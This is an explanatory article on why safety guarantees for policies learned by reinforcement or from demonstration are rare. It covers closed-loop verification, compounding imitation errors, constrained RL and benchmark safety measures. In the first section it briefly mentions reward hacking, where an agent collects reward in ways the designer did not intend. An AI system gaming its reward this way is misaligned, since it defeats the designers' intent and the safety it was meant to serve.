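# Safety guarantees for policies learned by reinforcement or from demonstration: why they are rare, and which assurance methods can supply them

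## What a safety guarantee for a whole task would have to say

Robot arms, drones, driver-assistance systems and aircraft collision-avoidance software increasingly make decisions using a function learned from data, instead of rules engineers wrote by hand. A machine that makes decisions is called an agent, and the function that maps its observations to its actions is called its policy. Control engineers, who designed such functions long before any were learned from data, call a policy a "controller", or a "neural controller" if it is a neural network.

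A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the surroundings it observes next. This closed loop between policy and environment is much of the reason safety is hard to establish. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, but a car that brakes a little late ends up in a different situation, perhaps one its training never contained. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats this feedback as the main reason methods for checking ordinary neural networks cannot be applied unchanged.

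In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent takes in each state. The learning algorithm then runs the agent through many attempts and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

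Learning from demonstration needs no reward. A demonstrator, such as a human driver or an existing controller, performs the task while a recorder stores the demonstrator's observations and actions. The algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation. Small prediction errors can compound as they carry the policy away from the recorded situations.

Neither procedure includes a step that proves anything about safety. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point to reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward in a way the designer did not intend, and to overfitting in imitation. They add that rewards and demonstrations are poorly suited to stating a requirement that extends over time, such as "never enter this room while someone is in it".

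### A car, an obstacle and a brake

For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a gap d between them. Every 0.1 s the policy observes d and v and chooses a braking rate a, from zero up to 5 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s the speed falls by 0.1a and the gap shrinks by 0.1v − 0.005a. Control engineers call the physical system under control the "plant". These two equations are the plant model, meaning that the analyst assumes they describe how the plant responds to actions.

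At full braking the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, so it can stop within the distance d only if d is at least v²/10. That is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

Now suppose the car is doing 20 m/s with 30 m to go. A monitor that checks only for collisions would report no problem. But even under full braking, the car reaches the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s, and none of the twenty control decisions in between can improve that outcome. The margin d − v²/10 shows why. Full braking keeps the margin constant, gentler braking shrinks it (by 2 m for each step without braking at 20 m/s), and no available action increases it, so a negative margin stays negative.

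*Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses a term from control theory, the viability kernel, for the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for all time. From any state outside the kernel, failure follows within finite time whatever the controller does. Requiring only that the policy avoid failure states at each step is therefore not enough, because it may reach a state where no action satisfies the requirement. For the braking car, the kernel is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10. Vehicle researchers call the states outside the kernel inevitable collision states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of another road user who swerves into the vehicle's path so abruptly that a crash is unavoidable.

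Such states are common when hazards appear late. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts obstacles into the path of learned driving models, labels a sample unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would prevent the collision. At a look-ahead of 0.5 s, 22% of the samples in one of its two collections and 28% in the other were unavoidable; at longer look-aheads, none were. The criterion ignores steering, so a swerve might have prevented some of these collisions. No safety guarantee can cover starts like these, whether or not the policy is learned.

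### Three claims that differ in their quantifiers

"The car stops safely" can mean at least three things, and they call for quite different evidence.

A safety guarantee can mean that the policy earns a high reward on average over the starting states and disturbances that are likely to occur. (A disturbance is any influence that the policy does not choose, such as wind or sensor noise.) In an average, good runs can offset bad ones. If 999 approaches earn a reward of 1 each and one ends in a crash with a reward of -100, the mean is still about 0.9. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scale of safety levels. Methods that only penalise violations, or that bound their expected total cost, are on the lowest level, where the system "encourages" safety.

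A safety guarantee can also mean that the probability of failure in a run is below some number p, with a stated confidence, when runs follow a stated distribution. The confidence limits the chance that a lucky set of test runs produced a false bound. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each time step, so the probability of failure can grow with the length of the run. A policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 0.9999 at every step may fail in up to 1% of ten-second approaches, because each approach has a hundred steps.

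The third meaning, which involves no probability, is that the system is in a safe state at every moment up to the horizon (the length of time the claim covers), for every start in a stated set and under every disturbance in a stated set. Manganaris and colleagues use this form to describe different verification methods in the same terms, requiring every trajectory that starts in a set I to satisfy a specification. A task-wide guarantee has to take this form, and one start in the set that leads to an unsafe state is enough to disprove it.

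The strongest guarantee is not always necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints only where a single violation is catastrophic, and soft ones for exploration in simulation or where the system can recover from a small overshoot. Hard constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour.

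ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how far the second claim can be from the third. It advises the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its designers computed the advisories as a very large lookup table, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that approximate it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested these networks in 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated random encounters. For aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near mid-air collision, roughly one in 88,000. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches would have contained none.

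The same-altitude figures would appear to support a claim of the second kind, with p at one in 50,000, by a comfortable margin. The corresponding claim of the third kind is false, and Bak and Tran's exhaustive method usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. Some of its counterexamples were in regions where sampling had found no collisions. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an own-aircraft speed above about 452 feet per second, but the exhaustive search found one at 882 feet per second.

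### Relative to a model, a specification and a domain

A guarantee that covers "every start" and "every disturbance" has to specify which starts and disturbances it includes, and it has to define "safe." *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the proof or bound connecting the two. Brunke and colleagues likewise write that safety guarantees for robots can come only from the assumptions in the problem statement. People who formally verify ordinary software have long made such assumptions explicit. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes how they specify the environment as a separate part of the problem so that others can inspect the assumptions behind a proof.

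For a controller, the guarantee depends on three things that someone has to write down: the plant model; the specification, a precise statement of which states or behaviours count as safe; and the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Bak and Tran's study is a good example because it includes all three.

Bak and Tran's plant model has an intruder that flies straight at constant speed and an own aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, with perfect sensors. The specification requires the aircraft to be at least 500 feet apart horizontally at the moment vertical separation is lost. The operating domain covers own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, with the system active once the aircraft are within 60,760 feet of each other. The model's assumptions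 are generous, but the full claim still failed. When Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the claim, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, and with collisions checked once per second. The proof failed again for speeds between 950 and 1,000, and the original networks produced a collision at 964.

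The braking car is a simpler example of the same dependence. If a wet road halves the available braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. A proof that assumed 5 m/s² is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the wet road.

A policy can also satisfy a specification without doing the task. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies "the gap never becomes negative", so the specification has to add that the car eventually gets where it is going. Formal languages such as linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", can state such combinations precisely.

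Suppose the domain includes pedestrians who step out 10 m ahead of the car. No policy can meet the guarantee at 20 m/s, so the car must keep to about 10 m/s wherever someone might appear. Enlarging the set of disturbances makes the guarantee more valuable, but it also restricts the car to more cautious behaviour, and past some point no useful policy satisfies the guarantee.

The main disagreement is over how well anyone can write these things down for an open environment. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, where feasible by conservative over-approximation, which means including everything that can happen and possibly more. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that such models worked well for device drivers and memory protocols, where the boundary between system and environment is clear, but warns that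 for a vehicle in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still name the unpredictable physical environment among the main obstacles and describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. This objection is strong for city streets but much weaker for two aircraft in open sky or a car on a test track, which are the kinds of settings most existing proofs cover.

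### Checking one decision and checking a trajectory

Even with all three components in place, an analyst has to choose what to check. Marzari and colleagues divide the field by this choice.

A single-step property concerns one evaluation of the policy. The analyst fixes a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and asks whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. For example, a robot with a laser range-finder might be able to go forward, left or right. X contains all sensor readings within a small tolerance of "obstacle directly ahead", and the property fails if any of them makes the policy choose "forward". The question involves only the network, so a general-purpose network verifier can answer it without a model of the robot.

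A multi-step property concerns the closed loop of policy and plant. No trajectory that starts in a given set of initial states may ever enter the set of unsafe states. The analyst now needs the plant model to determine where each action leads.

A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail the multi-step property. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's policy obeys the rule "at 30 m or less from the obstacle, brake fully" for every speed and every gap in that range. If the car starts at 20 m/s with 100 m to go, the policy coasts for 70 m, brakes fully at 30 m as required, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Every decision passed the check, but the rule was wrong for that speed, and examining the network alone could not have revealed this.

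Something similar happened with the ACAS Xu networks. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for neural networks, reports proving two properties, each for 42 of the networks. Under both properties, the network never issues "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Bak and Tran's closed-loop collisions are consistent with those proofs. In one, the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system orders a turn back into the intruder's path.

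Single-step checks can still guarantee safety for a whole task if the rule they check comes from a multi-step argument. For the braking car, such a rule is "brake fully whenever d is less than v²/10 + 0.1v", which gives a threshold of 42 m at 20 m/s. The extra term allows for one step without braking, so a policy that obeys the rule never lets a non-negative margin turn negative. Checking the policy against the rule is a single-step problem, but finding the rule and knowing that it suffices required the plant model.

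Most existing tools verify only a single step. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' table of methods cover several steps, and they found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. Most methods also assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, which the survey lists as an open problem.

The methods that engineers attach to learned policies yield claims of different kinds:

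| Method | Claim it yields | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bounds from test runs | Failure probability below p, at a stated confidence | Test runs that follow the same distribution as use |
| Falsification (a directed search for failures) | A concrete failure if the search succeeds; no guarantee if it does not | A simulator or the real system |
| Network verification | Every single decision over a set of inputs has a stated property | The network alone, with no plant model |
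| Closed-loop reachability | No trajectory from a set of starts becomes unsafe within the horizon | A plant model and bounds on the disturbances |
| Certificates (functions of the state whose behaviour proves the claim) | Trajectories stay safe, or converge to a target, for unlimited time | Proof that the certificate's conditions hold over the whole relevant set |
| Run-time override | The executed actions stay safe, whatever the policy proposes | A model good enough to show when to intervene, and a fallback that works |
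| Regulatory assurance | A documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable in the operating domain | Evidence from the other methods, and an assessor's judgement |

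## Learning from demonstration: how small errors take the policy outside its data

Behaviour cloning is the most widely used way to learn from demonstrations. The demonstrator, whom researchers call the expert, performs the task n times for T steps each. The algorithm then searches a class of candidate policies for the one that best predicts the expert's action a from the state s, which in the simplest version means the one with the lowest loss:

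L(π) = (number of recorded steps at which π(s) differs from a) / (nT)

For continuous actions, such as a braking rate, engineers usually replace the count with the squared difference between π(s) and a.

This loss measures the policy only in states that the expert reached, not in those that the policy's own actions lead to. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors compound as a result. Their bound on how much worse the policy can perform than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

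### Where the square comes from

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so a run of T steps has a total cost of at most T. Suppose also that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and let ε be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert in a state picked at random from the expert's runs.

Until its first disagreement with the expert, the learned policy takes the expert's actions and so meets the same states. The chance that it disagrees at some point in the run is therefore at most ε added up over T steps, or Tε. After that first disagreement, it may be in a state unlike anything in the recordings. At worst, each remaining step then has a cost of 1, for a total of at most T. The expected extra cost over the expert's is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

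Suppose a policy errs in one state out of a thousand and the task lasts 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds for the braking car, which makes ten decisions per second. T²ε is then 1,000, which is also the largest cost a run can have. Every policy satisfies this bound, even one that fails from the first step, so the bound is uninformative. Lowering it to 1 would require an error rate of one in a million.

The argument pessimistically assumes that nothing goes right after the first mistake, which is sometimes close to the truth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training, the learner always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. With the same ε and T as above,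 the learner makes an average of one mistake per sequence when it receives correct inputs, and about 284 by Kääriäinen's formula when it receives its own outputs.

### What the recordings leave out

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind often doesn't help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a human player's demonstrations. The track floats in space, and the cloned policy kept falling off. Extra laps of data made no difference because the laps were nearly all alike and almost never showed the kart in trouble. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy would get stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed Mario in that position.

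A good expert avoids the situations a learner most needs to learn to recover from. Suppose an expert always stops the braking car gently, at 2 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 m, so the expert starts braking 100 m before the stopping point and has 25 m left when the car has slowed to 10 m/s. The recordings therefore contain no state in which the car is going 20 m/s with 60 m to go, and no braking harder than 2 m/s².

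If the learned policy starts braking two seconds late, it reaches that state. The crash is still avoidable, since full braking needs only 40 m and even 3.4 m/s² would be enough. But a policy trained only on values up to 2 m/s² may well predict 2 again, and then the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. The training loss doesn't reflect this error, because the state has no weight in it. Another reason the data lack near misses is that, in physical systems, recording them means deliberately bringing the system close to an accident.

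### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing data. It first trains a policy by ordinary behaviour cloning, then runs that policy and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the right action. These labelled states join the dataset, the algorithm trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never visit.

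On the floating track, the DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after fifteen. A method from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, which gradually shifts control from the expert to a random mixture of learned policies, still fell off about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This follows from comparing a run that the expert controls throughout with runs in which the learner controls the first step, then the first two, and so on, before the expert takes over. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states, giving the learner all T steps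 adds at most uTε. With u = 5 and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 5, instead of 1,000.

This is a large improvement when the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps. Ross and colleagues note that in the worst case u is proportional to T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. This can happen with the braking car. At 20 m/s with 41 m to go, the car has 1 m more than it needs to stop. One step without braking uses 2 m, and after that no expert can prevent the collision. If a collision counts as a cost of 1 at every remaining step, u is nearly T. DAgger's bound is therefore weakest near the edge of the viability kernel, where a safety guarantee would matter most.

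DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training and knows the right action in positions they would never have got into themselves. Half-trained policies have to be allowed to run, which is riskier outside simulation. A kart that falls off a virtual track is returned to the middle, but a real car might be wrecked in the first few rounds. The theoretical guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. The ε in the bound also depends on how well any policy in the class can fit the enlarged dataset, including its difficult states.

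### Discrete actions: a bound without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned whether the expert needs to be on call. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives less probability to the expert's recorded actions. They counted errors by the run instead of by the step.

In the simplest case, the expert never randomises. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of all runs. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, however long the runs are. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, one can therefore be 99% confident that every candidate that fits all the data departs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

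The expected loss compared with the expert is then at most about R × log(number of candidates) / n, where R is the difference between the best and worst total reward a run can earn. For a task with a single reward at the end, R is fixed, so the bound does not depend on the horizon T. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T. This matches the growth DAgger achieves when mistakes are recoverable, but does not require the further questions to the expert that DAgger needs.

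Foster and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and varied the length of the task. With rewards scaled to keep the totals comparable, the shortfall against the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer. They also proved that querying the expert cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions about the class of policies.

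This result requires the policy class to contain the expert's own policy and the learner to use the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns when every step carries reward. It also returns for experts that randomise, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's. The kart experiment probably fails the first condition, since its policy was a linear function of the pixel colours in a 25 × 19 image, and a human driver's steering is unlikely to be linear in those colours. This may be why DAgger helped so much there.

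### Continuous actions: exponential growth

The results so far count an action as correct only if it matches the expert's exactly. This is reasonable when the choice is between left, right and straight on, but it also counts braking at 2.001 m/s² as wrong when the expert brakes at 2. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner sees n noise-free samples of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. The learner can approximate the function to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching the function exactly at a new point is zero. The error rate ε in the earlier bounds is therefore 1, which makes the bounds useless.

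With continuous actions, it matters whether small differences grow or die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. They show that small errors can still grow in some systems that are stable in this sense both on their own and under the expert's control.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y. In the relevant part of the demonstrations, x starts at zero and the expert keeps it there, so the recordings do not show how to respond when x is not zero. They do show how the expert responds to y, and that response cancels the influence of y on x.

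Now suppose the learner copies the expert's response to y but has to choose a number a as its own response to x. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in one system and by −0.9 + a in the other. These factors are 2.3 apart, so whatever a the learner chooses, one of them has a magnitude of at least 1.15. In that system, any error in x grows by at least 15% per step. An expert who knows which system it is in can bring x to zero in one step, by using a = −1.4 in the first or a = 0.9 in the second.

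Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems. In the system with the factor 1.4, the influence of y pulls x back towards zero, and the expert's action removes this influence. The learner fails because it imitates one half of the expert's strategy and never saw the other half. The initial error in x comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

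The resulting theorem covers every algorithm that learns from the expert's recordings alone and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that varies smoothly with the state, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every state. For any such algorithm, there is a system in the family where the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The growth factor is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. This is a worst-case result, so a particular robot may behave far better.

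Rapid error growth is less surprising when the system is unstable on its own. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a hundred steps multiply it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 1.4 m. An expert would correct the deviation long before that, but demonstrations from an expert who never deviates don't show the corrections. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, with a growth factor of 2ᵀ and no restriction on the policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

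In a simulation of the stable construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training while its error in use rose. Over long runs, random actions and no actions both did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settles down if left alone. Selecting a policy by its validation loss, as is standard in supervised learning, would have meant picking one of the worse ones.

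### Ways around the exponential result

For stable systems, the theorem depends on every part of the definition of "simple". A one-dimensional system similar to the construction shows why. At each step, it multiplies x by a fixed factor, either +ρ or −ρ, with ρ above 1, and the learner doesn't know the sign. No smooth policy without memory can keep x small in both cases. But a policy that alternates between the correction for + and the correction for − will apply the right one within two steps, after which x stays at zero. Choosing between the corrections at random also works eventually, though x can grow large first.

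Two techniques that roboticists already use fall outside the definition in similar ways. With action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before observing again, so its actions depend on an earlier state. A diffusion policy generates each action by refining random noise in several stages, and its randomness can differ from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning and that chunks of four or eight actions did better still, but they call their evidence on this point preliminary.

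*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the chunks are long enough, the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. While the policy carries out a chunk, it doesn't react to the state, so it cannot amplify its own errors, and in a stable system they fade. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof assumes that the learned policy would stabilise some stable model of the system, though this model need not be accurate.

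In experiments on a simulated tool-hanging task, success rose sharply when the robot executed longer chunks of actions. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action brought little benefit. The policy in that task commands positions for the robot's gripper, and a low-level controller tracks them, which makes the combined system stable. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

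The braking car fails the condition as well. If it is going 1 m/s too fast, nothing in the plant model corrects the speed, and the gap shrinks by an extra 0.1 m at every step. Chunking also delays reactions. Eight actions last 0.8 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m without the policy using any new observations.

For unstable systems, the expert's data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in all directions. Zhang and colleagues describe a practical way to get a weaker kind of spread, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course in the same directions that a policy's errors would, so the recordings contain the expert's corrections.

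If the expert stabilises the system and the policies and dynamics are smooth, training on half noisy and half clean runs keeps the deployed policy's error at most proportional to T times its error on this mixed data. In two simulated locomotion tasks, one batch of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger or better, and the expert never had to look at the learner's states. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy at high noise levels.

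Noise of this kind can cover only a small neighbourhood of the expert's path. For the car to reach 60 m at 20 m/s, the noise would have to cancel the expert's braking completely for twenty steps in a row, which cannot happen if it varies braking by only 0.5 m/s² either way. The demonstrations would then include small corrections but no near misses. Stronger noise would produce some near misses, at the risk of an accident, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise in every direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

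### Average cost, not every start

All of these bounds are on expected cost, averaged over starting states drawn from the same distribution as the expert's. They also compare the learner with the expert rather than with a specification, so a perfect copy of an expert that crashes in 1% of approaches would satisfy them and crash just as often.

In the earlier calculation, the learned policy departs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of runs. If every departure ends in a crash, that allows nearly 20 extra crashes in 10,000 approaches, and the bound doesn't show which approaches they occur in. If one approach in a thousand begins at 20 m/s with 45 m to go, where hard braking still works, the policy could crash in all of these approaches and still satisfy the bound. Some error measures also don't fully reflect how severe an error is. Zhang and colleagues cap the error at each step at a constant,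 so a car that leaves the road altogether can count the same as one that drifts moderately.

An expected cost can at best support a claim about the probability of failure, which test runs can also support. Ruling out failure from every start requires knowing the largest error in a region. Zhang and colleagues' proof includes an intermediate result of this kind. If the learned policy stays within a certain tolerance of the expert at every state in a narrow tube around the expert's path, then a run from the same start never strays from that path by more than a stated distance. Behaviour cloning does not check this condition. Its loss is an average over the recorded states, so a policy can have a very small average error and still exceed the tolerance somewhere between those states.

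## Reinforcement learning: average reward, and states the training never covers

In reinforcement learning, an agent trains on the consequences of its own actions, including the states that its mistakes lead to. This removes the main weakness of behaviour cloning. But the algorithm still optimises average reward, and even a long training run reaches only some of the states that the policy may encounter in use.

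The average in question is the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (between 0 and 1), and E is the average over starting states, disturbances and any randomness in the policy π.

Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000, and compare a policy for the braking car that never crashes with one that brakes later and crashes in one run out of 100,000. Braking later gets the car there a little sooner, which adds 0.02 to the reward per run. The crashes reduce the average reward by 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 per run, so the second policy's expected return is still 0.01 higher, and an algorithm that maximises expected return perfectly will choose it.

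A real algorithm has to estimate these averages from runs. A batch of 10,000 runs contains no crash with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. In about nine batches out of ten, late braking therefore appears to gain 0.02 with no downside. In a batch that contains one crash, the crash lowers the average by 0.1.

Raising the penalty to 10,000 makes the safe policy better on average, but late braking still scores higher in nine batches out of ten. If the crash happens in one run out of a million, its expected penalty is 0.01 again. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions per second, a crash 20 seconds away counts for only 13% of its full penalty.

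### A budget for expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which assigns a non-negative number to unsafe events, and a threshold d. The aim is to maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below d.

Lagrangian methods turn this constraint back into a penalty, but the algorithm sets the size of the penalty itself. It maximises

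(expected return) − λ × (expected cost − d)

and raises λ while the measured cost is above d, then lowers it when the cost is below. The policy can end up swinging from one side of the limit to the other. In the experiments of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of such oscillations.

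Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the constraint at every update. It searches only policies whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's. Among those with an estimated cost of at most d, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, it reduces cost as fast as it can, without regard to reward.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* how this recovery step can go wrong. Their counterexample amounts to a robot that can stay put for no reward or enter a corridor, where one action earns a reward and the other is a violation. An untrained policy sometimes picks the wrong action, so entering the corridor more often raises the expected cost. With a limit of zero, CPO therefore never makes the robot more likely to enter than it was at the start, although the best policy always enters and avoids the bad action. Their alternative, SB-TRPO,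 requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75% in their experiments), which leaves the rest of the update free to improve reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost if the number of states is finite and a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version relies on estimates from samples and has only a local guarantee.

A limit d on expected cost permits some violations whenever d is above zero. Suppose each step in violation costs 1 and d is 25, a common limit in benchmarks. A policy can meet the limit with 25 violating steps in every run, or with 250 in one run out of ten and none in the others. If instead a crash costs 1 and d is 0.001, the constraint allows an average of one crash per thousand runs. Setting d = 0 rules out violations, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore means that violations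 have probability zero. But a zero limit is awkward for Lagrangian methods. The measured cost can never fall below the limit, so λ can never decrease, and Wagner and colleagues note that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value.

### Tail risk and the worst case

Risk-averse methods change the objective. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst runs, say the worst 1%. For the late-braking policy, the worst 1% of 100,000 runs is 1,000 runs, one of which is the crash. Their average is 0.02 − 1,000/1,000 = −0.98, relative to the safe policy's zero, so this criterion correctly rejects late braking.

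The average over the worst 1% of runs favors the safe policy only if crashes are common enough. If the crash happens once in ten million runs, that average is 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01 for late braking, which again scores higher than the safe policy. The estimate also depends on the batch containing a crash. In the nine batches out of ten without one, every late-braking run looks better than the safe policy's runs, including the worst 1%.

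A worst-case objective maximises the lowest return over a stated set of starts and disturbances. It has the same form as a task-wide guarantee, and under it a policy that brakes late scores badly however rarely it crashes. The algorithm has to find the worst disturbance for each policy it considers, and if the search misses the crash, the late-braking policy can still score well. The set also has to be limited carefully, because if it includes an unavoidable collision, every policy's worst case is a crash and the objective no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

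### What the benchmarks count as safe

Most published results concern expected cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Training took 500 million steps and was repeated with ten random seeds. The problem as defined requires the cost limit to hold from every state, but the paper counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25.

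By this test, a Lagrangian version of PPO (a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small) was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which increases its penalty while the policy exceeds the limit, had the highest reward in eight but was safe in only 71%. Unconstrained PPO was safe in 12%.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports a stronger-sounding result, that its method, MICE, had zero constraint violations throughout training on a set of locomotion tasks. The threshold was again 25, so a "violation" probably means exceeding this limit rather than any single unsafe event.

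Wagner and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of episodes without any violation at all. They set the cost limit to zero for every baseline and trained for 20 million steps. Their results for one task, in which a simulated robot steers towards goals among hazards, show how far the two measures can diverge. (TRPO is another algorithm with limited updates, and FOCOPS solves nearly the same update problem as CPO by a cheaper method.)

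| Method | Average reward | Average cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

Under the usual cost limit of 25, the first three methods would all count as safe. Yet about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. Across the four hardest navigation tasks, every method that kept at least 80% of its episodes free of violations earned a negative reward.

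SB-TRPO did much better on some easier tasks, with no violations in 99% of episodes on a circling task and in practically all episodes on a task with a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to sparse cost signals and to noise in estimates from finite samples, the same difficulty as in the batches without a crash. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

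### The coverage coefficient

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded data, without running it. This avoids dangerous trial and error, but the algorithm has to judge the new policy from data that another policy collected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes how well this can work.

Let d_π(s, a) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and let d_D(s, a) be the share of the recorded steps with that state and action. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

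C = max over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Suppose a new policy for the braking car spends 1% of its time braking hard at close range, but the car is in that situation in only one of every 100,000 recorded steps. C is then at least 1,000.

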